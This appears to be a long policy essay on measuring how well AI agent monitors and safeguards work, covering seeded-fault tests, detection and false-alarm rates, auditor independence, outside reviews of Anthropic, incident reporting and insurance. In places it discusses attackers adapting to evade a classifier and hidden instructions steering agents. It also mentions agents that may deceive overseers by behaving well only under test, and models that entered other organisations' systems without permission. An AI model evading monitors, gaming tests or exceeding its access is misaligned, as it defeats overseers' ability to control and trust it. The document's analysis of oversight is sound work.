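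Reviewers can know that they will be tested, as long as they don't know when. American airports have found it difficult to keep such tests secret. In their covert tests, someone tries to carry a prohibited item through security. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report from the audit office of the US Congress, describes how the Transportation Security Administration hired a contractor to repeat tests that local staff had been running at 40 airports. According to the agency's officials, screeners did worse in the contractor's tests. The officials suspected that screeners had known about the local tests in advance, and one small airport had trouble finding testers its screeners wouldn't recognise.

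The tester should also count false alarms, and repeat the test with fresh faults whenever the agent's model or the monitor changes. The safety company Apollo Research ran a similar test for Anthropic after Anthropic strengthened its classifier, using artificial attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but it also missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught, which a retest using only the old misses would not have shown.

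### Fictional weapons in real bags

Many airports use a seeded test called threat image projection. The system adds a prerecorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, she checks the bag again with the added image removed. European rules require extra training for screeners who find too few of the fictional items.

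Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, checked whether these scores reflect how well screeners find real objects. They used data on 1.2 million projected images and 1,184 covert tests from one European airport over four years. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher at detecting the projected images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item in a covert test.

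But the scores overstated how well screeners detected real items. Screeners found 79% of these, a lower share than of the fictional ones. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who scores 90% shouldn't be expected to find 90% of actual threats. The scores are better for comparing screeners or following one group over time. An overseer should be equally careful with a monitor's score on planted faults. It may be a good way to choose between two monitors but still overstate how many real faults either catches.

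The airport also needed about 100 projected images per screener in the earlier years to separate stronger screeners from weaker ones with moderate reliability. At its rate of 2.9%, that took about 3,400 bags per screener. By the last half-year, it needed 189 images for the same reliability, because most screeners scored so well that they differed less. They may have become more skilled or learned to recognize the images. A company that keeps planting the same faults would face the same uncertainty.

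Projection is also supposed to make screeners better by giving them more threats to find and telling them how they did. The evidence for this is mixed. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016), volunteers searched images for simulated tumours. Either two people checked each image, or one person checked it but also saw many extra images with tumours, which raised the share of images with a tumour from 4% to 44%. The extra tumours led to more hits and more false alarms, but there was no convincing evidence that people had become better at telling images with tumours from images without them.

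In earlier studies that Chen and Howe describe, short bursts of frequent targets made baggage screeners more accurate. But in another experiment, showing people a water bottle in 44% of trials didn't help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. If reviewers of agents are similar, planting many trivial faults won't help them much in noticing a rare disaster.

### How many trials are enough?

In Anthropic's test of manual approval, people stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. A different set of testers would probably have produced a slightly different figure. If p is the share caught in n independent trials, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

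p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For Anthropic's figures, this gives a range of about 12% to 16%. If someone repeated the experiment many times and calculated the range each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true rate.

The formula assumes that one trial tells us nothing about the next. This is reasonable here because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Suppose instead that 117 testers had each seen nine. There would still be 1,053 trials, but a careless tester would probably miss most of her nine, so the later ones would add less information. The variance grows by a factor of

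1 + (m − 1)r

where m is the number of trials per tester and r measures how alike one tester's results are, from 0 to 1. If r is 0.3, the variance is 3.4 times as large and the interval widens to about 10% to 17%. If every tester either caught all nine or missed all nine, r would be 1 and the interval would be about 7% to 20%.

A perfect score leaves some uncertainty too. If a monitor misses a share q of faults, the chance that it misses none in n trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. A monitor with no misses in 100 trials could still have a miss rate of about 3%, and one with no misses in 300 could still have one of about 1%. To rule out a miss rate above one in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a miss.

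Repeating the same trial doesn't help nearly as much as adding a new one when estimating how often a control fails. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether hostile instructions hidden in material an agent reads could make the agent do harm. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the three Anthropic models tested with the classifier on. If those attempts were independent, the true success rate could be as high as 0.4%. But Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios and tried each ten times. If an attack that fails once would always fail, there were effectively only 72 trials, and the success rate across similar scenarios could be as high as 4%.

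A large sample can also give a precise miss rate for a risk other than the one an overseer cares about. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of the 52 real dangerous actions (an interval of roughly 9% to 30%) and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data (about 4% to 7%). The second figure is more precise, but the first is more useful to a company worried about its agent's ordinary mistakes.

### Why most alarms may be false

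Even with a good monitor, most alarms can be false if harmful actions are rare. Suppose a monitor catches 89% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless ones. Anthropic reported both figures for its classifier, though from separate tests. The table shows what would happen in a million actions:

| Dangerous actions | Dangerous actions caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
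|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8,900 | 3,960 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 890 | 3,996 | 18% |
| 100 | 89 | 4,000 | 2% |

The monitor is equally good in all three rows. In the last row, an executive who saw 4,089 blocked actions might think she had avoided thousands of disasters, when she had avoided at most 89. Her staff would have to review about 45 false alarms for every real one and might well stop reviewing them.

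A vendor can raise a monitor's detection rate by accepting more false alarms. Anthropic's classifier first applies a fast filter, which missed 6.6% of the real dangerous actions and flagged 8.5% of ordinary ones. A slower second stage rechecks the flagged actions, which cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. In the last row of the table, the filter alone would produce about 85,000 false alarms. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the vendor also gives the false-alarm rate for the same version and settings.

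### Faults that nobody planted

A tester can only plant the kinds of fault she has thought of. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, gives the example of a picture-cropping tool that Google introduced on Android phones in 2018. In 2023, researchers found that the saved files still contained the parts people had cropped out. Böhme compares security testing to fishing with a net. Some fish will always slip through, but the net is still useful, and its owner can improve it after each escape. A company with AI agents can likewise add every fault its controls miss in real use to the next seeded test.

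A measured detection rate also stays accurate longer for mistakes than for attacks. If an agent and its work stay the same, last month's rate for accidental deletions is a fair guide to next month's. Attackers look for whatever the monitor misses, so the rate can fall as they learn. The classifier that Apollo tested ended with a miss rate of 7%, but Anthropic warns that this isn't the rate on real traffic, because the attacks were artificial and designed to find the classifier's weak points. A determined attacker might still evade the classifier more often than Apollo did in a two-week pilot.

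People and AI models may also recognise a test. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 airport screeners rated 600 projected images and judged that 34% had a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. A screener could learn to look for these oddities instead of weapons. An AI monitor could make a similar mistake if planted commands had a style that real ones lacked. A company can check for this by asking someone to sort planted faults from real ones. If that person can do it easily, the monitor may be able to as well.

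Whether an agent recognises a test matters much more when a company is trying to measure how often the agent attempts harm than when a tester writes the harmful actions and inserts them. Rauba and colleagues noted that some models deceive their overseers, so an agent might behave well only when it notices a test. Harmful attempts would then seem rarer than they are, and the company might give the agent too much access even if its estimate of the monitor's detection rate is accurate.

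### From detection to protection

A monitor can detect an action too late to prevent harm. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, recommends comparing the shortest time an agent needs to do damage with the time it takes to raise an alarm and stop the agent, measured under a realistic workload. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar measure of the time from the agent's action to the alarm, then to a person's review, and then to the repair.

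Delays can greatly reduce what a control is worth. In the earlier example, a company expected to lose $50,000 a year from the possible destruction of its production database. Suppose a monitor detects 90% of the commands that would destroy it, but staff stop only half of the detected commands in time. The monitor prevents 45% of the expected loss, or $22,500 a year. An overseer who treated the detection rate as protection would value the monitor at $45,000 a year.

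The average detection rate also counts all faults equally, regardless of how much harm they would cause. Suppose a tester plants 90 faults that would cost $1,000 each and ten that would cost $100,000 each. If the monitor catches 86 of the cheaper faults and four of the expensive ones, its detection rate is 90%, but it would prevent only about 45% of the harm.

When several controls work together, a company needs to know what each one adds. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes measuring the share of planted flaws that both the AI monitors and the human reviewers miss. This is a good test of the whole system, but it doesn't show which control is catching the flaws. Raftari suggests adding controls one at a time as well as together, though this is untested.

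In Trajectory Labs' tests, none of the attacks on Anthropic's models succeeded with the classifier on. With the permission checks bypassed and no additional safeguards, only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded. The models were already resisting almost all of these attacks, so the extra controls could have stopped only about one in 1,100. Crediting the controls with all 720 failed attacks would greatly overrate them, though they may do much more against other dangers.

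### Measuring harm in ordinary work

The most direct way to measure a control's protection is to compare the harm with and without it. A company could give a monitor to a randomly chosen half of its teams in January and to the rest in July. The difference in harm between the two halves before July would reflect late alarms, faults that nobody had thought to plant, and users who bypass the monitor. Gaube and colleagues say that researchers still need to establish methods for evaluating how well human oversight works.

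Serious harm is usually too rare for a single company to do this well. Suppose a team without a monitor has a 5% chance of losing its database in a year, and a good monitor cuts this to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a researcher would need to follow about 280 teams with the monitor and 280 without it for a year. If the monitor cut the risk only to 4.5%, she would need about 28,000 of each. A company can instead count smaller, more common harms, such as files that staff have to restore from backups, but it then has to assume that the monitor works about as well against serious harms.

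A company can also check a random sample of the actions its monitor allowed. Unlike a seeded test, this can reveal kinds of harm that nobody expected, but finding rare events takes a lot of work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* estimates that there are 50 to 100 million transcripts of AI agents' work a week and that people review between 0.00005% and 0.0001% of them, or about 50. If one in 10,000 transcripts contained serious harm and people picked their 50 at random, they would find a harmful one about every four years.

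The reviewers could find more harm by sampling risky actions more heavily. Suppose 1% of actions touch production data, and these include 80% of the harmful ones. An action drawn from this group is then 80 times as likely to be harmful as one drawn from all actions. The company should still check some of the other 99%, and account for how heavily it sampled each group when it estimates the total. Reviewers can also miss harm, so the company should plant a few known faults in their sample to estimate how often they do.

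Insurers see the losses of many customers, so they could make comparisons that no single company can. But these comparisons can mislead if companies with one control are also more likely to have others. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies with agent monitors and 1,000 without, and that 800 of the first group have well-tested backups, compared with only 200 of the second. If 1% of companies with such backups make a claim in a year and 6% of the others do, whether or not they have a monitor, the first group will make 20 claims and the second will make 50. The monitors would seem to prevent 60% of claims when they actually prevented none.

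An insurer can adjust for backups if it asks about them, but careful companies will probably differ from careless ones in ways that no application form covers. Claims also leave out losses that are too small to insure or that nobody notices, and by the time enough claims have come in, many companies will have replaced the agent. Insurers that ask only whether a company has a monitor treat the best and the worst monitors alike. If they also asked for the results of seeded tests, they could find out whether companies with higher detection rates lose less, much as Buser and colleagues used covert tests to check the scores of airport screeners.

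## What would make reports about AI safeguards believable?

Suppose a vendor runs a seeded test and reports that its monitor catches 90% of harmful actions. A customer deciding whether to believe the figure would benefit from knowing who paid the person who produced it, who else has seen the evidence, and what the vendor or its auditor would lose if the figure were false. Economists used a randomised trial of pollution audits to test how much such things matter.

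### Auditors that a factory can't choose

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in waste water and chimney gases, and sends a report to the state regulator. Auditors could lose their certification for filing inaccurate reports, but the factories chose and paid them, and hardly anyone checked their work.

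Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe what happened when they changed these terms for a random half of 473 factories. The new terms applied for two years:

- A random draw decided which auditor each factory had to use.
- The auditor received a flat fee from a common pool instead of a payment from the factory.
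- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to these checks earned more.

The researchers also sent the colleges to some of the factories that had kept the usual system. There, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit, often by a small margin. Auditors working under the new terms were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Many audit firms worked for both groups of factories at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new terms, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

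About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories with the new terms. A few extremely dirty factories in the other group account for part of that gap, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so those slightly above it had little reason to change. More truthful audits seem to have reduced pollution mainly at factories where they could lead to those penalties.

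Money explains some of the dishonesty. A full audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, but factories under the usual system paid 24,000 on average, so an auditor who took every reading would often have lost money. The new flat fee of 45,000 rupees covered a full audit, but inventing the readings was still more profitable. It could save an auditor about 26,000 rupees, while the most accurate auditors earned only 17,500 more than the least accurate. Auditors probably also feared losing their certification or their place in the scheme.

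Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Without checks, a factory could bribe its assigned auditor, and without random assignment, an auditor would still win business by being lenient. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but no group received it alone.

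The trial also had an advantage that an AI auditor may lack, because two people with the right equipment can measure the same chimney and expect similar answers. The closest equivalent for an agent's monitor is a seeded test, which a second team could repeat with new faults.

### The auditors AI companies are hiring

In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump, and they have since agreed to a set of deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company will hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

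So far, these arrangements look more like Gujarat's usual system than like the trial:

| | Usual audits in Gujarat | Audits in the trial | AI companies in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The factory | A random draw | The AI company |
| Who pays? | The factory | A common pool | The AI company, in Anthropic's deal with Accenture |
| Who repeats the auditor's tests? | Almost nobody | Independent colleges, for 20% of readings | The accord's deadlines don't mention this |

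Anthropic accepts that this is a weakness. When it announced that it would pay the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it from inside the company, it added that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). A pool for six companies would be fairly easy to set up. Each could pay according to its revenue, and an outside party could assign the auditors.

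The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because companies will hire auditors a month before they have to finish the standards. Each company sets its own standards, so if one requires its monitor to catch 90% of planted faults and another requires only that a monitor exist, both could pass their audits. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that the accord has no penalties for missing its dates. The White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding rules, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

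Independent auditors would still need specific claims to audit. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of verification is premature because AI companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says in a heading that catastrophic harm from a certain kind of hidden flaw is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". An auditor could test that claim only if it came with a number and a way to measure it.

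Cotra, who works at the evaluation nonprofit METR, would rather have outsiders investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy what works, and scientists who gain nothing from faster AI development could join the discussion. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. This last benefit is the most relevant to audits, since a verdict published without evidence doesn't show how strict the auditor was.

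Cotra is mainly concerned with the risk that humanity loses control of AI, which is much harder to measure than whether a monitor stops accidental deletions. An auditor could start now on everyday mistakes, using a seeded test and a target the company has set in advance.

### What METR could see and readers couldn't

METR has reviewed one company's claims about its own safety. In an August report, Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developer doesn't want. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed in October that the risk was probably low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently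 ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

An executive who heard only that an outside reviewer had agreed with Anthropic might think the reviewer had praised its safeguards. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year if nothing stops it. Weak controls that prevent 10% of disasters leave a risk of 0.09%, and strong controls that prevent 90% leave 0.01%. Both risks are low. If a more capable successor has a 5% chance, the weak controls leave 4.5% and the strong ones 0.5%. A finding of low risk for the first model is therefore weak evidence of how well the same controls would work on its successor.

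Jurkovic and colleagues based their review entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version know about this only because METR mentioned it, and they still can't tell how much weaker the monitoring was.

Redaction was more extensive in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose when its findings depended heavily on redacted material. This let readers know that much of the support for METR's conclusion was hidden. But METR also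 wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers couldn't judge between them, look for mistakes, or find out whether the redactions had mostly removed bad news.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of how much a redaction can change the impression a report makes. In August, Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate, but readers couldn't tell how close that estimate was to two or how uncertain the company was. This mattered because METR thought the models had plausibly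 crossed an early warning threshold, although it agreed that catastrophic risk was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

Partial evidence may not help buyers much either. In Erlei's experiment, accuracy scores alone did not clearly improve people's results when nine of the ten systems were low-quality.

A company may redact a report for reasons other than hiding bad news. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so the company lets evaluators see what it can't publish. This is a sensible compromise if readers have good reason to trust the evaluators. Evaluators should at least say whether the redacted material matters to their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with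 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, tells readers that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

People dispute whether METR is independent enough to deserve that trust. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the October review or redact any part of it, though it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. Anthropic has since given six METR evaluators much the same access as employees. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explains that the company can't veto what they publish, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

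SE Gyges's essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could withdraw its access at any time. Some METR employees also have strong social ties to people at AI companies, according to a METR disclosure the essay quotes, and an accountant with such ties might have to step aside.

The October review is good evidence that METR will criticise Anthropic in public. An earlier review also seems to have had some effect, since METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its February report to reflect changes the two had discussed. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it isn't short of money. But SE Gyges is right that an evaluator whose access depends on the company's goodwill risks losing that access by being harsh. A law that guaranteed access would remove that risk.

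### Reporting incidents when honesty looks bad

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, Fortune reported. A customer might choose a rival with a shorter list, even if the list was shorter only because the rival had looked less hard.

Dividing the number of incidents by the amount of agent activity doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of these cases after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, or one for every 47,000. After finding a fourth, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious, which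 brought the rate down to one for every 120 million. The rate fell because Anthropic had added hundreds of millions of transcripts in which such a case was much less likely, not because the models had become safer.

A company that finds an incident has a reason to keep quiet. Suppose that reporting it would cost $2 million in lost sales, while staying silent would carry a 10% chance that the incident comes out anyway, at a cost of $10 million. Silence would then cost $1 million on average, which is less than reporting. A fine of more than $10 million for concealment would make reporting cheaper than silence. Reporting would also be cheaper if customers treated a prompt report as a sign of good monitoring and the lost sales fell below $1 million as a result.

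Laws in California and the EU require some disclosure. A California law that took effect in January 2026 makes developers of the most advanced models report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. They have 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which wouldn't be enough in the example above. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office.

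These duties cover severe harm and the most powerful models, so a company whose coding agent deletes a customer's database usually won't have to report it. The reports also go to officials, and California plans to publish only anonymised summaries. Officials may learn a lot from them, but customers can't use them to compare vendors. A customer could instead use her contract to require the vendor to report incidents, including near misses, by a set deadline.

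American aviation has made it less risky for pilots to report their mistakes. They can send confidential reports to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Something similar could work for AI agents, at least for incidents that harmed nobody outside the company. Researchers could learn from the reports which faults are common, but not how often they occur, because nobody would know how many incidents had gone unreported.

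### Making the seller pay for failures

A seller that has to pay when its product fails has a reason to make accurate claims. Liability, warranties and insurance can all create that reason, but not equally well.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member countries must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product doesn't need to prove that its maker was careless. If the maker refuses to hand over relevant evidence, a court can presume that the product was defective, so hiding a bad test result can hurt the maker's case. But the directive protects only individuals and doesn't cover the loss of data used for professional purposes. The software company that loses its production database would have to rely on its contract, in which the vendor has probably disclaimed responsibility.

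It could ask for a warranty instead. Suppose a vendor promises to pay $100,000 if its monitor allows the agent to destroy the database. With the good monitor from the earlier example, the chance of this in a year is 1%, so the promise costs the vendor an average of $1,000 a year. With the weak monitor, the chance is 4.5% and the average cost is $4,500. The $3,500 difference is so small that a vendor with a weak monitor could afford to make the same promise.

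Suppose the vendor promises to pay the customer $100,000 if its monitor catches fewer than 90 of 100 faults that the customer plants. A monitor that catches 95% of such faults has about a 1% chance of failing, so the promise costs its vendor about $1,100 on average. The vendor of a monitor that catches 60% would almost certainly lose the $100,000. A warranty on a test therefore separates good vendors from poor ones far better than a warranty on losses. However, it doesn't compensate the customer for an actual disaster, and the two sides have to agree on what counts as a fair fault.

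Insurance moves the cost of AI failures to a company that has a direct interest in knowing how well controls work. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. The company behind the AIUC-1 standard also arranges insurance for AI agents. Doing so could give it a reason to test agents honestly if it lost money when certified agents failed, but less of a reason if it mainly earned commission.

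Other insurers are becoming less willing to cover the risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI claims from general liability cover. An overseer who assumes her ordinary business policy covers her agents should check it for such a clause.

Insurers have reason to be cautious, because they have little record of losses from agents, and vendors replace the models every few months. Many customers could also suffer the same failure at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about ten claims a year and quickly learns what to charge. If all 1,000 companies use the same model and the same fault hits them all, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.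 The expected cost is $10 million a year in both cases. But in the second case the insurer could go decades without a claim and learn little about the risk, just as an overseer learns little about whether a control works from years without an incident.

An insurer in that position can't set a fair price from past claims, so it has more reason to require seeded tests as a condition of cover. It would also need to have the customer bear part of each loss, because a fully covered customer might become careless.

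### Objections to publishing more

Companies can game a published score. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published the death rates of heart surgeons' patients. The economist David Dranove and colleagues found that surgeons and hospitals responded partly by avoiding sicker patients, which improved the scores but left very ill people worse off. A monitor's vendor could turn away customers with complicated systems, or define harmful actions so narrowly that its monitor catches nearly all of them. Testing every vendor's monitor on the same faults would prevent this, as long as the tester kept replacing the faults. But vendors could still neglect dangers the test doesn't cover.

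These measures would be expensive for small companies. A $50,000 audit takes 5% of the revenue of a vendor that sells $1 million a year, but only 0.005% for one that sells $1 billion. Large vendors might welcome a rule that drove out their competitors. To reduce the burden, a common pool could charge small vendors less, and a rule could apply only to agents with access to valuable systems. Vendors could also share a set of planted faults, since designing good ones is a large part of the cost.

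A report on what a monitor misses could also help attackers. This is a good reason to keep individual faults secret, at least until the vendor has fixed them, but a much weaker reason to hide the overall detection rate. An attacker who learns that a monitor misses 17% of dangerous actions still doesn't know which ones. Giving the details to an outside evaluator is also risky because attackers can target the evaluator. METR, one such evaluator, disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. In the other, attackers probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

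Perhaps the hardest objection to answer is that few auditors know how to test AI agents. Auditors in Gujarat needed degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and they had standard methods for measuring pollution. AI auditors would have no settled methods for examining many of the risks. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

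A large, well-known firm may reassure a board without having the expertise to test an AI agent's controls. A regulator could check for that expertise by testing auditors, much as Rahaman's team tested security scanners on an online shop with known flaws. It could give each auditor an agent with 30 hidden faults in its controls and publish how many the auditor found.

### When the seller doesn't know either

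Most of these remedies are meant for cases where somebody knows the truth and needs a reason to tell it. If a vendor sincerely believes that a poor monitor works, a penalty for lying won't change what it says. Paying its auditor from a common pool won't help either if the auditor can't detect the problem.

A rule that punishes only deliberate lies could discourage vendors from testing their safeguards. Suppose a vendor thinks there is a 30% chance that its monitor has a fault that would cost customers $200,000. A test would cost $10,000 and a repair $40,000. If the vendor has to pay for its customers' losses whether or not it knew about the fault, then on average doing nothing costs it $60,000, while testing and repairing any fault costs $22,000, so it tests. If it is liable only for claims it knew to be false, it can save money by not testing. A duty to publish every test result has a similar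 drawback, because a vendor can avoid bad results by running fewer tests. Lawmakers or customers who want results published should therefore also require a minimum amount of testing.

Outside access can help even when nobody is dishonest. Anthropic's first search for incidents missed a set of transcripts in which the model turned out to have internet access. It found them, and with them its fourth incident, while collecting transcripts to give to METR. The repeated readings in Gujarat would have exposed a badly calibrated instrument as well as an invented number.

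Pooling incident reports also helps vendors learn which faults to plant in their tests. A vendor that has never seen its agent destroy a backup may not think to test for that until it reads about another vendor's accident. Vendors have to describe what happened in enough detail for others to recreate it, because a count of incidents is less useful for designing tests.

Searches for past incidents need testing too. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier stage of its wider search had flagged. The search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but four cases are too few to give a good estimate of how often it misses incidents. A search that missed a quarter of incidents would still have about a 32% chance of finding all four, and one that missed half would have about a 6% chance. The company could get a much better estimate by hiding a few hundred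 invented incidents among the transcripts before its next search.
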